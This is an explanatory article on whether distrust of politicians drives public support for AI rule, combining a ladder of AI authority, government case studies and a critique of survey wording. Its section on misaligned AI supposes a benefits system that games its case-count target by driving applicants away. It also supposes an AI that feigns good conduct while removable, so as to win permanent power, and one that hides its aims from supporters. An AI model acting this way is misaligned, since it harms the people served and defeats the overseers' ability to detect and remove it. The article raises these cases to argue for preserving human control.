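# Distrust of Politicians and Public Support for Rule by AI

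## What it would mean for an AI to rule

Since the late 2010s, survey researchers have asked people in Europe and elsewhere whether they would let artificial intelligence (AI) make decisions that politicians now make. Sizable minorities say yes, and one poll found a majority. IE University, in Spain, polled 11 countries after the first year of pandemic lockdowns and reported that 51% of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm.

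Rule by AI can mean several things. According to the university's headline, half of Europeans wanted robots to replace their MPs. Going by María Pérez-Ortiz's paraphrase in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, the survey question was narrower, and asked about reducing the number of MPs and giving the freed seats to an algorithm. If an algorithm held forty seats in a parliament of four hundred, the other members could outvote it as they could a small party, but if it held all four hundred, it would make the law alone. In the same survey, a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a civil servant for deciding their welfare payments or a work visa. In that role, the algorithm would apply rules that parliament still wrote.

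AI rule, in the strict sense, means that an AI system makes binding public decisions without needing human approval. Much of what people call "AI in government" does not meet this definition.

### A ladder of authority

The arrangements differ in who can stop the machine, and at what point. In order of how much authority the AI holds:

1. Advice: the AI recommends, and officials decide.
2. Veto: the AI decides, but an official can refuse the decision before it takes effect.
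3. Appeal: the AI decides with no official in between, but the person affected can contest the result.
4. Dismissal: the AI's decisions are final, but people can remove the AI.
5. Permanence: the AI's decisions are final, and nobody can remove it.

The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the country's cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). A cabinet seat does not necessarily give the system power. That January, the cabinet's secretary-general told an audience in Davos that AI may inform decisions while "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", as the UAE Cabinet recorded in *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

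From 2014, Poland's job centres used a scoring program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. It used 24 data points, including age, disability and answers to a computer-based interview. Clerks could accept or refuse each result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they refused just under 1 in 100. Clerks mostly lacked the time to think a case through and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision, which suggests that the low refusal rate didn't simply reflect the program's accuracy. Poland's Supreme Audit Office also found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the group that was offered little help. The program was originally meant to be advisory, but in many offices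 its result was effectively final. A formal right to override an AI may therefore give people little control over its decisions in practice.

Sweden relies on appeals to check automated decisions. The Swedish National Audit Office, in *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), counted 148 million decisions by 13 agencies in 2019. Computers made 121 million of them, about four in five, with no official involved. These included income tax assessments and decisions on parental benefit and learner's permits for drivers. Under the Government of Sweden's *Administrative Procedure Act* (2017), an agency may decide automatically, and anyone it decides against has three weeks to appeal to an administrative court. This is not AI rule, however, because none of the 121 million decisions used AI. Uppsala University's *Complex decisions require human skills* (2025) reported in October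 2025 that Sweden still had no fully automated AI decisions in the exercise of public authority.

British law leaves more room for automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation that uses personal data to make a significant decision about someone, without meaningful human involvement, must tell that person, hear their side, let them contest the decision and give them access to a human who can intervene. These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban that had narrow exceptions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. How useful these rights are depends on whether people can find out what went wrong. Even with Sweden's simpler programs, the Swedish National Audit Office found that some automated decisions lacked clear and readable documentation, and that agencies did far too little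 to check whether the decisions were correct.

The nearest public case of an AI whose decisions are final but which people can dismiss is SKAI, though it fits only partly. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund presented this AI system in October 2025 and described it in Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) as an independent board member with voting rights. Its vote extends to strategic and financial decisions, according to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025). But SKAI has only one vote on the board, so it decides nothing alone. The state that owns the fund can presumably take the seat away, but Kazakh citizens can't, and that difference matters for the whole ladder. Authority is revocable, in the sense that counts for democracy, when the people subject to it can take it back by an ordinary procedure such as a vote or a court ruling. An AI that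 only a president can switch off doesn't meet that standard, because its authority is close to permanent for everyone else.

No government has given an AI power that nobody can take back, but an AI might gain such power without a law granting it. The philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) describes Amazon warehouses in which an algorithm places each item wherever there is shelf space. The method is efficient, but if Amazon's managers switched the algorithm off, as they are free to do, workers could not find anything. A state that ran its tax or benefit system this way could lose the practical ability to stop using the algorithm while keeping the legal right to do so.

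Real arrangements don't always follow the order of the ladder. Polish jobseekers had no right to challenge the computer's result or to demand that a human review it, so they had no appeal. The system as a whole could still be dismissed. The Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided which data the program used, and the government then moved to abolish it. The point where AI rule begins is also slightly unclear. AI rule clearly includes appeal and every rung above it, but an arrangement with a veto counts only if the decision takes effect unless someone objects, not if it waits for an official's consent.

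### Algocracy, and why people accept a government

Danaher uses the word algocracy for a system of government organised around computer algorithms, which gather and arrange the data behind decisions and so constrain what people in the system can do. He took the word from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who held that prices steer people in a market, laws in a bureaucracy and algorithms in an algocracy. The term covers much more than AI rule, including Sweden's tax computers and the Polish scoring program used alongside a clerk. But Danaher expressly sets aside the case of machines that seize control of government and exercise power in their own interest.

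Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. He thinks growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, and so threatens legitimacy even where the algorithms work well. He doubts that human review is enough to solve this. Systems that learn their own rules from data often cannot give a reason that a reviewer could check. When they can, ordinary citizens would need experts to interpret it, and power would pass to the experts. Danaher does not conclude that governments should remove these systems. He grants that they can catch tax evaders whom overworked officials miss, and that a carefully built one might be less prejudiced than the person it replaces.

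That trade-off makes sense only if people accept authority for more than one reason. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) describe three, taken from the political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt. People may accept a government because they have a say in it (input legitimacy), because its procedures are open and accountable (throughput legitimacy), or because it delivers good results (output legitimacy). An AI can fall short on each, since citizens may have no influence over the data and criteria it uses, may be unable to follow how it reaches a decision, and may doubt that its decisions are any better.

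The two researchers tested this in an online experiment with 572 people that compared three ways of dividing up the EU's annual budget: politicians decide, an AI decides, or politicians choose among an AI's suggestions. Respondents saw the existing human arrangement as the most democratic. They rated the mixed arrangement no worse than the human one on procedure and results, but tended to see the AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. The experiment covered one modest sample and one kind of decision, but its ratings varied with the AI's role, which is reason enough not to treat "support for AI in politics" as a single quantity.

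People who care only about results are the most likely to go further. Danaher builds on an argument that the philosopher David Estlund formulated in order to criticise it. The argument is that if political questions have better and worse answers, and some group knows the answers best, then that group should be in charge. The same reasoning applies to a machine, and it gives no reason to stop short of permanent rule as long as the machine keeps getting the answers right. Yet someone who cares only about results has a strong reason to keep the power of dismissal, since that is how a public gets rid of a ruler whose results have turned bad.

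### A ruler with aims of its own

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Suppose an employment agency trains a system to reduce the number of open cases, and the system learns that the quickest way to do so is to make applying so tedious that people give up. The agency wanted people to find work, but it trained the system on a number that usually falls when they do.

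An AI can govern badly without being misaligned. One that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes is doing what its user intends, and its subjects still have plenty to fear from it. The dictator's aims and a misaligned AI's aims both differ from the public's, but no person chose the misaligned AI's aims, so no one can be persuaded, bribed or voted out to change them.

People can contain the harm from a misaligned AI as long as they can overrule or remove it. Officials can ignore bad advice, clerks can refuse a bad result, courts can overturn a bad decision, and voters can get rid of a system that repeatedly makes bad decisions. The damage lasts until people notice the problem and act on it. If no one can remove the AI, the damage lasts as long as it rules. A chance of misalignment small enough to accept in a program that sorts benefit claims could therefore be too high for a permanent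 AI government.

Permanence also deserves separate attention because years of good service from an AI that people can dismiss are weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. An AI that can plan ahead, and whose aims differ from the public's, can pursue those aims better if it stays in office, so it has reason to govern as people like while they can still remove it. Its record would look much the same as that of a well-meaning AI. Public approval has the same weakness, because people who vote an AI into permanent power can rely only on what they know at the time and can't vote again when they learn more.

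### From distrust to support

Could distrust of politicians lead people to support such a ruler deliberately? For the answer to be yes, five things have to hold:

1. Many people distrust political institutions.
2. Some of them want an alternative to elected politicians.
3. They see AI as an acceptable one.
4. They would act to give it real authority.
5. They would keep supporting it knowing that it pursues aims of its own.

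Evidence for one of these premises is not evidence for the next. Someone who distrusts parliament may want better politicians or more referendums, and have no interest in doing without elections. Someone who does want an alternative may be thinking of a general or a panel of economists. Others may like the idea of an AI in parliament because they are enthusiastic about technology and have no grievance, so they add to the survey totals without supporting the argument. People who express support in a survey also may not act on it, since answering a pollster risks nothing and giving up the power to remove a government might risk a great deal.

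If 60% of people met the first premise, and 60% of those remaining met each later one, fewer than 8 in 100 would be left at the end. These percentages are invented, but they show that many people can meet the first premise while few meet them all. Even so, a determined 8% can matter a good deal in politics.

The fifth premise is the most demanding, because of the word "knowing". A misaligned AI might keep its supporters by hiding its aims. That would be dangerous, but those supporters would have been deceived and would not have knowingly chosen a ruler with purposes of its own. The 51% result does not bear on this premise either. In Pérez-Ortiz's paraphrase, the algorithm in the question would use people's data "to maximise your interests", so those who said yes were accepting an AI that works for them.

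## Surveys that ask whether AI should replace politicians

The 51% result comes from an annual survey that IE University's Center for the Governance of Change, which studies technology and policy, has run since 2019. Other organisations have since asked similar-sounding questions in the United States and around the world, and the share of people who say yes ranges from under 4% to 75%. The range is so wide partly because the AI would have no power at all in some questions, while in one it would decide what rights people have.

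### Running the country

The first survey took place in January 2019. It covered 2,576 adults in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK, according to IFLScience's *Would a third of Europeans really prefer a robot prime minister?*. However, IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) lists Portugal as an eighth country. Rubio and Lastra's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) reports that one in four respondents favoured "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country".

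Support varied considerably by country. Gizmodo reported 43% in the Netherlands and about 30% in Germany, Ireland, Italy and the UK. If these figures and the overall 25% are correct, support in France and Spain must have been well below average.

The 2019 wording is hard to place on the ladder of authority. An AI that makes decisions itself belongs at appeal or above, but a respondent could easily have pictured a minister signing off on every decision, which the wording doesn't rule out. Journalists had the same trouble. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) first reports that a quarter of people want AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians, then a few lines later that they want AI to "guide" decisions, which is only advice.

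Diego Rubio, who directed the centre at the time, said that the result "probably relates to the growing mistrust citizens feel towards governments and politicians". IE University also saw a "strange paradox" in the fact that a quarter of respondents favoured AI in government, while 70% wanted politicians to take strong measures against automation and 56% worried that robots would replace most human jobs. There may be no paradox, because 25% and 70% add up to less than 100%, so the respondents who favoured AI in government could have been entirely different people from those who wanted measures against automation.

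In 2021 the centre instead asked 2,769 people about giving an algorithm seats in a smaller parliament, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows*, which carries a CNBC report. In Spain 66% were in favour, in Italy 59% and in Estonia 56%. Majorities opposed the idea in the UK (69%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%). Over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour, while most people over 55 thought it a bad idea.

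This would be AI rule only if the AI held a majority of the seats. CNBC's paraphrase of the proposal didn't specify how many seats the AI would get or whether voters could take them back. So the 51% includes people who would accept very different arrangements, and perhaps some who mainly wanted fewer politicians.

It also leaves no room for people without an opinion. IE University reported that 31% of Britons supported the change, and CNBC reported that 69% opposed it, which add up to 100%. Most people had presumably never thought about an algorithm in parliament, so they must have either picked a side or been left out of the count.

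The contrast was sharper outside Europe. About 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing parliamentarians with AI, while 60% of Americans opposed it. But Chinese citizens do not choose their national legislature in competitive elections, so they would lose much less control than Americans, who can vote their representatives out.

The figures of 25% in 2019 and 51% in 2021 don't show that support doubled in two years, because the two surveys asked about different proposals in different sets of countries. In the Netherlands, support rose by at most one percentage point. In 2019, 43% of Dutch respondents were in favour, the highest share that Gizmodo lists. In 2021, 56% were against, so no more than 44% can have been in favour, yet the Netherlands was then one of the more reluctant countries surveyed.

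### Laws, rights and armies

In 2025, a more drastic proposal had about as much support among young American voters as the proposal on parliamentary seats had among Americans of all ages. The polling company Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online between 31 October and 2 November, and published the results in *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025). The Heartland Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for free markets and small government, sponsored the survey.

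Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the questions in full. The survey told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians. It then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an advanced AI system authority over the majority of public policy decisions. Of all respondents, 41% supported the proposal (20% "strongly"), 49% opposed it and 10% weren't sure.

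The next question was whether to revise the Constitution so that an AI would determine the rights of individuals and families, including rights to do with speech, religion, property and government authority. Of the respondents, 36% were in favour and 56% against. Another question was whether to give an AI control of all the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war, which 35% supported and 56% opposed.

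Control over most policy belongs on one of the two highest rungs, dismissal or permanence, depending on whether the remaining lawmakers could take the power back, which the question doesn't specify. Control over constitutional rights is closer to permanence. A court can overrule a government because the constitution sets limits that the government can't simply rewrite. An AI that determined what rights people had against "government authority" would be setting the limits on its own power, so a judge would have no independent basis for overruling it. Control over the largest armies also comes close to permanence, because nobody else would have the force to remove the AI if it refused to give up power.

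Support fell by only five or six percentage points as the proposals became harder to reverse, a much smaller drop than one would expect. Perhaps about a third of young likely voters really would accept all three arrangements, or perhaps many respondents answered from a general feeling about AI without weighing each power separately. The three totals aren't enough to tell which, because they don't show how many people said yes to all three.

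Men were more favourable than women. On control of policy, 46% of men and 37% of women said yes. The ideological split was larger, with conservatives the most favourable. Adding strong and moderate support in the demographic tables from Rasmussen Reports gives 55% of conservatives, 45% of moderates and 28% of liberals. Conservatives were also the most willing to let an AI determine rights (50%, against 25% of liberals) and command armies (49%, against 24%). Support for AI control of policy was 54% among people who called religion very important in their daily lives and 22% among those who called it not at all important. Support also differed by age, even within this young sample. It was 53% among those aged 25 to 29 and 27% among those aged 35 to 39.

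Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland Institute's Emerging Issues Center, described the result as "an AI strong man mentality" among young people disillusioned with traditional institutions, and called the trend incredibly dangerous. The sponsor was therefore not promoting AI rule, though a group that warns of a danger benefits from a poll in which the danger looks large.

Kendal's explanation does not fit the tables very well. Donald Trump was president at the time of the poll. Among young voters who strongly approved of his performance, 57% supported AI control of policy, compared with 24% of those who strongly disapproved, who were among the least supportive groups. If anger at the people in power were the main cause, support should be higher among those who disapproved. This isn't decisive, because disapproving of a president differs from distrusting institutions, and Trump's opponents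 may value human lawmakers because they can restrain him.

### With or without human supervision

Unlike these questions, the centre's 2024 survey let respondents choose how much human control to keep over six kinds of government decision. For each decision, they could accept a fully automatic AI, accept an AI with some human supervision, or reject AI altogether. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) reports the answers of 3,006 adults in ten countries, all members of panels that people join to answer surveys for small rewards.

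| Decision | Fully automatic AI | AI with human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching jobseekers with openings | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Deciding who gets welfare, and how much | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding who gets parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

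Full automation corresponds to appeal or a higher rung, and supervision corresponds roughly to a veto. For every task, two to four times as many people chose supervision as full automation. Support was also lower when more depended on a single decision. A bad traffic signal delays a driver by a few minutes, while a wrong parole decision can keep a prisoner in jail for years longer or put other people at risk.

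In the 2021 survey, a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a civil servant for welfare and visa decisions. Three years later, when respondents could also choose a supervised AI, only about one in eight wanted a fully automatic decision on welfare and one in ten on visas. The two samples covered different countries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many in the earlier group had no objection to a human check. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a similar preference among people surveyed in the UK and Japan for AI as a tool over AI as a decision-maker.

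It is unclear what respondents meant by supervision. When a computer program scored unemployed people in Poland to ration help, job centre clerks could reject its result but hardly ever did. Poles were nevertheless among the most supportive in 2024 of letting AI match jobseekers with openings. A third would have made it fully automatic, and only 14% were against. Matching people with jobs is a different task from rationing help, and many respondents may never have heard of the old scoring program.

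In addition, 86.5% of all respondents thought that governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for these tasks.

Another question in the same survey produced bigger headlines. The survey described an AI app that uses data on a person's political opinions to suggest candidates, then asked, "Would you trust this app to vote for you if it were possible?" Overall, 21.2% said yes. The share was 34.8% among people aged 18 to 24 and 34.0% among those aged 25 to 34, and it fell with each older age group to 8.8% among those over 65.

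The app would replace voters but not politicians, so this is not support for AI rule and has no real place on the ladder. Parliament would still make the laws, and anyone unhappy with the app could presumably fill in the next ballot themselves. The risk would come from scale. If a fifth of an electorate relied on one app, the company that designed it could decide a close election.

Some countries with strong support for giving parliamentary seats to AI had few people who would trust an app to vote for them. In CNBC's account of the 2021 survey, Spain had the strongest support for the seats of any European country, at 66%, but only 10.5% of Spaniards would trust the app, the second-lowest share of the ten countries. Most Dutch respondents opposed the seats, yet 30.2% would trust the app, behind only Poland and Romania. The British were the most reluctant on both questions, and just 7.0% would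 trust the app. A single underlying wish for government by machine probably doesn't explain both sets of answers, because the same countries would then rank near the top each time.

Because the app is imaginary, it is hard to judge how seriously people would take such an offer. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (de León, Votta and colleagues, October 2025) reported on a survey that asked more than 1,000 Dutch citizens how likely they were to consult ChatGPT or another AI tool about candidates, parties or election issues. Some 77% thought it unlikely and 13% answered "maybe", which leaves about one in ten. So fewer Dutch people expected to take an AI's advice than had been willing a year earlier to let an app cast their vote, even though advice gives AI less power. The surveys used different samples and asked about different tools. Respondents can imagine a voting app that works perfectly,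 whereas many of them will have seen ChatGPT get something wrong.

### Believing that AI would decide better

Quite a few people think an AI would make better decisions than their representatives but still don't want AI to make those decisions. The evidence comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI for companies and governments. In each of its Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people from some 70 countries answer questions online and vote on one another's opinions. The participants are mostly young and urban, and the project says the dialogues are not nationally representative polls.

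*People are relying on AI for emotional support*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 38% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. That figure covers three survey rounds between March and August 2025. In the project's ninth round, which had 1,103 participants, 36.6% agreed.

That answer is an opinion about ability, so it doesn't place the AI on any rung. In the ninth round, participants could also say how they would most like their community's decisions handled. About half (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. Even if all of that 3.7% believed AI could outdo their representatives, nine in ten of the people with that belief preferred another arrangement.

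The 3.7% may understate support for AI in national politics. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so participants were mostly rejecting the idea that anyone should decide in their place. Deciding for themselves is practical in a street or a village, but few people expect to vote personally on every national law, so more of them might accept an AI in parliament than in their own neighbourhood.

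The Collective Intelligence Project also asked about national laws, however, in a question that told participants to assume AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Many agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected, a reason that would still apply however well an AI performed. About a third of participants did not rule out AI lawmaking under that assumption, which is a larger group than one would expect from the 3.7%.

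A similar gap appears in what people want from AI in their own affairs. In the sixth round, 38% of participants thought AI could decide better than their representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten in the same round wanted an AI to ask permission before acting on high-stakes matters such as money or medical care. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, at least about 18% of participants must have held both views. So close to half of the people who rated AI above politicians, and possibly nearly all of them, wanted it to ask permission first.

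Three publications give different meanings to the project's best-known figure, 58%. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The same organization's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that 58% agree that AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, from the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, reports that in the fourth round 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so.

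The newsletter's version is very probably right. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants rated their trust in chatbots and in other groups, and the project then compared the ratings. The project's other figures for plain trust in chatbots are also close to 58%. *How the World Lives with AI* gives 55%, and Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, gives 56.6%. But the claim about better decisions conflicts with the 37% or 38% that the project reports elsewhere for almost the same question.

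Separate totals for trust in chatbots and trust in elected officials can't show how many people prefer the chatbot. If 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust elected officials, the share who trust the chatbot but not the officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusts both. Some people will also trust both but one a little more than the other, and the totals don't record that preference.

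The Collective Intelligence Project also reported a lower figure of 50% for participants who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, based on 3,076 people across its March, May and August 2025 rounds. If the figure for the May round, the fourth, was 58%, the other two must have averaged about 46%. Either trust changed a good deal within a few months or the project counted it differently in different publications. Based on these figures, about half of participants, or slightly more, trust their chatbot.

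Agnew reports that more participants distrusted AI companies (36.9%) than distrusted chatbots (15.5%), while 34.6% trusted the companies. The wording may explain part of the difference, since participants rated whether chatbots act in their best interests but whether companies "do what is right". Even so, trusting chatbots more than the companies that make them is an odd basis for giving chatbots political authority, because a company can retrain its chatbot whenever it likes. People who put the chatbot in charge would also be giving power to a company that many of them distrust.

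Politicians compared even less favorably with AI in a July 2026 YouGov survey, which asked 1,110 American adult citizens from an opt-in panel whether AI was better or worse at thinking than various people. For Donald Trump, 52% said AI was better and 19% said it was worse. The figures were 51% and 17% for Joe Biden, 45% and 22% for Kamala Harris, and 43% and 19% for JD Vance. The gap was narrower for Barack Obama, at 37% and 27%.

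The AI was the same in every comparison, so the differences between these figures mostly reflect what people think of the politicians. Party loyalty clearly affected the answers. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate AI above Trump and Vance, while Republicans were more likely to rate it above most of the other people on the list. Saying that a machine thinks better than Trump can be a way to insult him. When AI was compared with the average person, 33% of respondents thought it was better and 29% thought it was worse. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson came out slightly ahead of AI.

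Even a sincere answer would not show that the respondent wants AI to rule. A patient can believe that her surgeon knows far more about medicine than she does and still insist that nobody operate without her consent. In politics, people also disagree about what a government should aim for, and better reasoning doesn't settle whose aims should win. Someone might even fear what an AI would do with power because they think it reasons better than the president. YouGov's question about thinking gave respondents no way to express that fear.

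### The questions side by side

The table puts the main results together with the rung that each question implies. "None" means that the AI would make no public decision.

| Question | Rung | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI make important decisions about running the country? | Appeal or higher, but unclear | Adults in seven European countries, 2019 | 25% in favour |
| Should AI take some seats in a smaller parliament? | A vote among others; AI rule only with a majority | Adults in 11 countries, 2021 | Europe 51% in favour, China 75%; US 60% against |
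| Should AI decide welfare payments automatically? | Appeal or higher | Adults in ten European countries, 2024 | 12.4% in favour |
| Should AI decide welfare payments under human supervision? | Veto | Adults in ten European countries, 2024 | 46.2% in favour |
| Would you trust an AI app to vote for you? | None | Adults in ten European countries, 2024 | 21.2% yes; about 34% of those aged 18 to 34 |
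| Should AI control most policy decisions? | Dismissal or permanence | Likely US voters under 40, 2025 | 41% in favour |
| Should AI determine people's rights? | Close to permanence | Likely US voters under 40, 2025 | 36% in favour |
| Should AI control the largest militaries? | Close to permanence | Likely US voters under 40, 2025 | 35% in favour |
| Are you likely to ask an AI for election advice? | None; advice to a voter | Dutch citizens, 2025 | About 10% likely |
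| Could AI decide better for you than your representatives? | None | Online participants in about 70 countries, 2025 | 38% agreed |
| Would you most like an AI to make community decisions for you? | Appeal or higher | Online participants in 69 countries, ninth Global Dialogues round | 3.7% chose this |
| Does AI think better than Donald Trump? | None | US adult citizens, July 2026 | 52% said better |

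## How much of the support comes from the question

A survey can overstate support for AI rule because of how the question is worded or who answers it. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, 2025) reviewed research on public attitudes to AI and warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. The two surveys that produced the most striking headlines, the European one of 2021 and the American one of 2025, have different weaknesses.

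### Two proposals in one question

The 51% result comes from a question in IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* that asked for a single answer on two proposals, reducing the number of seats in parliament and giving the freed seats to an algorithm. Pollsters call this kind of question double-barrelled. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gives the example of asking how much confidence people have in President Obama to handle "domestic and foreign policy". Someone who trusts him on only one of these cannot answer accurately, so Pew advises asking two questions.

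In a referendum in September 2020, Italians voted on the first half of the European question by itself, and about 70% of voters approved cutting parliament from 945 elected members to 600. Four months later, 59% of Italians in the survey favoured cutting the number of members and giving the freed seats to an algorithm. In principle, all of the 59% could have wanted a smaller parliament and not much minded what happened to the seats. The algorithm may have put some people off, since 59% is less than 70%. The comparison is rough, because only about half of the electorate voted in the referendum and the survey probably reached about 250 Italians.

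Other answers in the same survey also suggest that the first half of the question mattered. Only about a third of respondents preferred an AI to a human for welfare and visa decisions, and a quarter preferred it for a mortgage, even though they were first told that AI is often more accurate than humans. An algorithm that votes on laws has more power than one that decides visa applications, so people should have been less willing to accept it. The extra support for it probably came from people who wanted fewer politicians or disliked the ones they had.

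### A preamble that argues for one side

Before asking about AI control of most policy, Rasmussen Reports told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with officials and that advances in AI had led some people to suggest a more influential role for it. A preamble like this gives people a reason to say yes but none to say no. Hearing that discontent is common may also make a drastic answer feel more ordinary. The question about constitutional rights had a similar opening, about Americans dissatisfied with the Constitution and the Supreme Court.

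The question then included the assumption that AI "continues to improve". Someone who thinks today's AI is unfit to govern could still say yes while imagining a future system that no longer makes mistakes, and that answer is easy to misread as support for today's AI. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question without the sentence about unhappy Americans, and described the AI as "capable of running the government more efficiently", which the pollsters had not claimed.

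Some of the wording may have reduced support for AI, however, because the phrase "take power away from most human lawmakers" sounds like a coup. A neutral version would leave out both that phrase and the complaint: "Who should make most decisions about public policy, elected lawmakers or an AI system, or are you not sure?" The pollster would name the AI first for half the respondents.

Pew's question, as reported, had no such preamble, and more respondents opposed its weaker proposal. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reports that 60% opposed AI having a role in decisions about how to govern the country. In the Rasmussen poll, 49% opposed giving AI control of most policy. The difference can't all be attributed to wording, because the samples also differed. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) covered 5,023 adults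 of all ages, recruited through random sampling of home addresses, while the Rasmussen poll covered only likely voters under 40.

### Agreeing, guessing and protesting

People tend to give a positive answer when they have no opinion or find a question confusing, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Research on conspiracy theories is especially prone to it. According to *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*, these studies often ask people whether they agree with a false claim, so some who appear to believe the claim may just tend to agree with statements.

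The same could be true of the 38% in the Global Dialogues who agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. A survey could check this by giving a random half of the participants the opposite statement, that their representatives could make better decisions than AI. If 38% agreed with the first statement and 75% with the second, the total would be 113%, so at least 13% of people would agree with whichever statement they saw.

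Others may make up an answer on the spot. The 2021 question about parliamentary seats had no "I don't know" option. Some other questions in the survey did, and 11% of Europeans chose it when asked about voting by smartphone and 41% when asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China. An algorithm in parliament was surely a less familiar idea than voting by smartphone. Only 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour of it, while 35% were "somewhat" in favour. In China, 75% supported the idea, but only 15% supported it strongly. Someone who formed an opinion a few seconds earlier would probably give a mild yes, though someone with carefully considered reservations might too.

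Respondents can also say yes to AI as a protest against politicians. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute suggested in Rasmussen Reports that many young people see institutions as so broken and corrupt that they ask "how could it get any worse" with AI in charge. Oscar Jonsson, academic director of the centre behind the European survey, pointed to a widespread perception "that politics is getting worse", according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). If they are right, some respondents were complaining about politicians, which is easy to do in a survey, and had little interest in AI. A pollster could test this by offering other remedies next to AI, such as more referendums or a new electoral system. If support for AI fell sharply, many of its supporters had probably just wanted something to change.

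### Careless and false answers

Opt-in panels pay people small rewards for each survey they complete, so some respondents rush through without reading the questions. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero.

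Pew also repeated several questions from a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". In Pew's random sample, 3% agreed, the same as in every other age group. The share of young adults who opposed legal abortion was 48% in the opt-in poll and 23% in Pew's, so opt-in polls can overstate support for common opinions as well as rare ones.

Estimates of how many people answer this way vary. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) compared six sources of online respondents. It classed 4% to 7% of interviews from opt-in sources as bogus, and 1% of those from panels recruited at random. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed a survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. Of these, 18% failed at least one of four trap questions, and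 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. The two studies used different tests, which may account for some of the increase.

These respondents can distort the results because they are more likely than everyone else to say yes. Kennedy and colleagues found that 78% of them approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obamacare, the health care law he opposed.

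Suppose that 20% of the public truly supports AI rule, that 15% of respondents answer carelessly, and that 70% of the careless ones say yes. Out of 100 respondents, 85 answer sincerely and 17 of them say yes. The other 15 add 10.5 more. The survey then shows 27.5% support, and more than a third of the apparent supporters never considered the question. In general:

*reported support = (1 − c) × t + c × y*

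Here *c* is the share of careless respondents, *t* is true support among the rest, and *y* is the share of careless respondents who say yes. Careless answers inflate support by a larger factor when true support is lower. With the same 15% of respondents careless and 70% of them saying yes, true support of 3% would show up as 13%.

The 70% is an assumption, and *y* depends on the question. When Kennedy and colleagues excluded respondents who approved of everything, 42% of the remaining repeat respondents still had a favourable view of Vladimir Putin, far above his rating among the public but well below 70%. If *y* were 42%, the result in the example would be 23.3%. In practice, the bogus interviews Kennedy and colleagues identified raised the share of opt-in respondents who thought the country was heading in the right direction by only two to four points.

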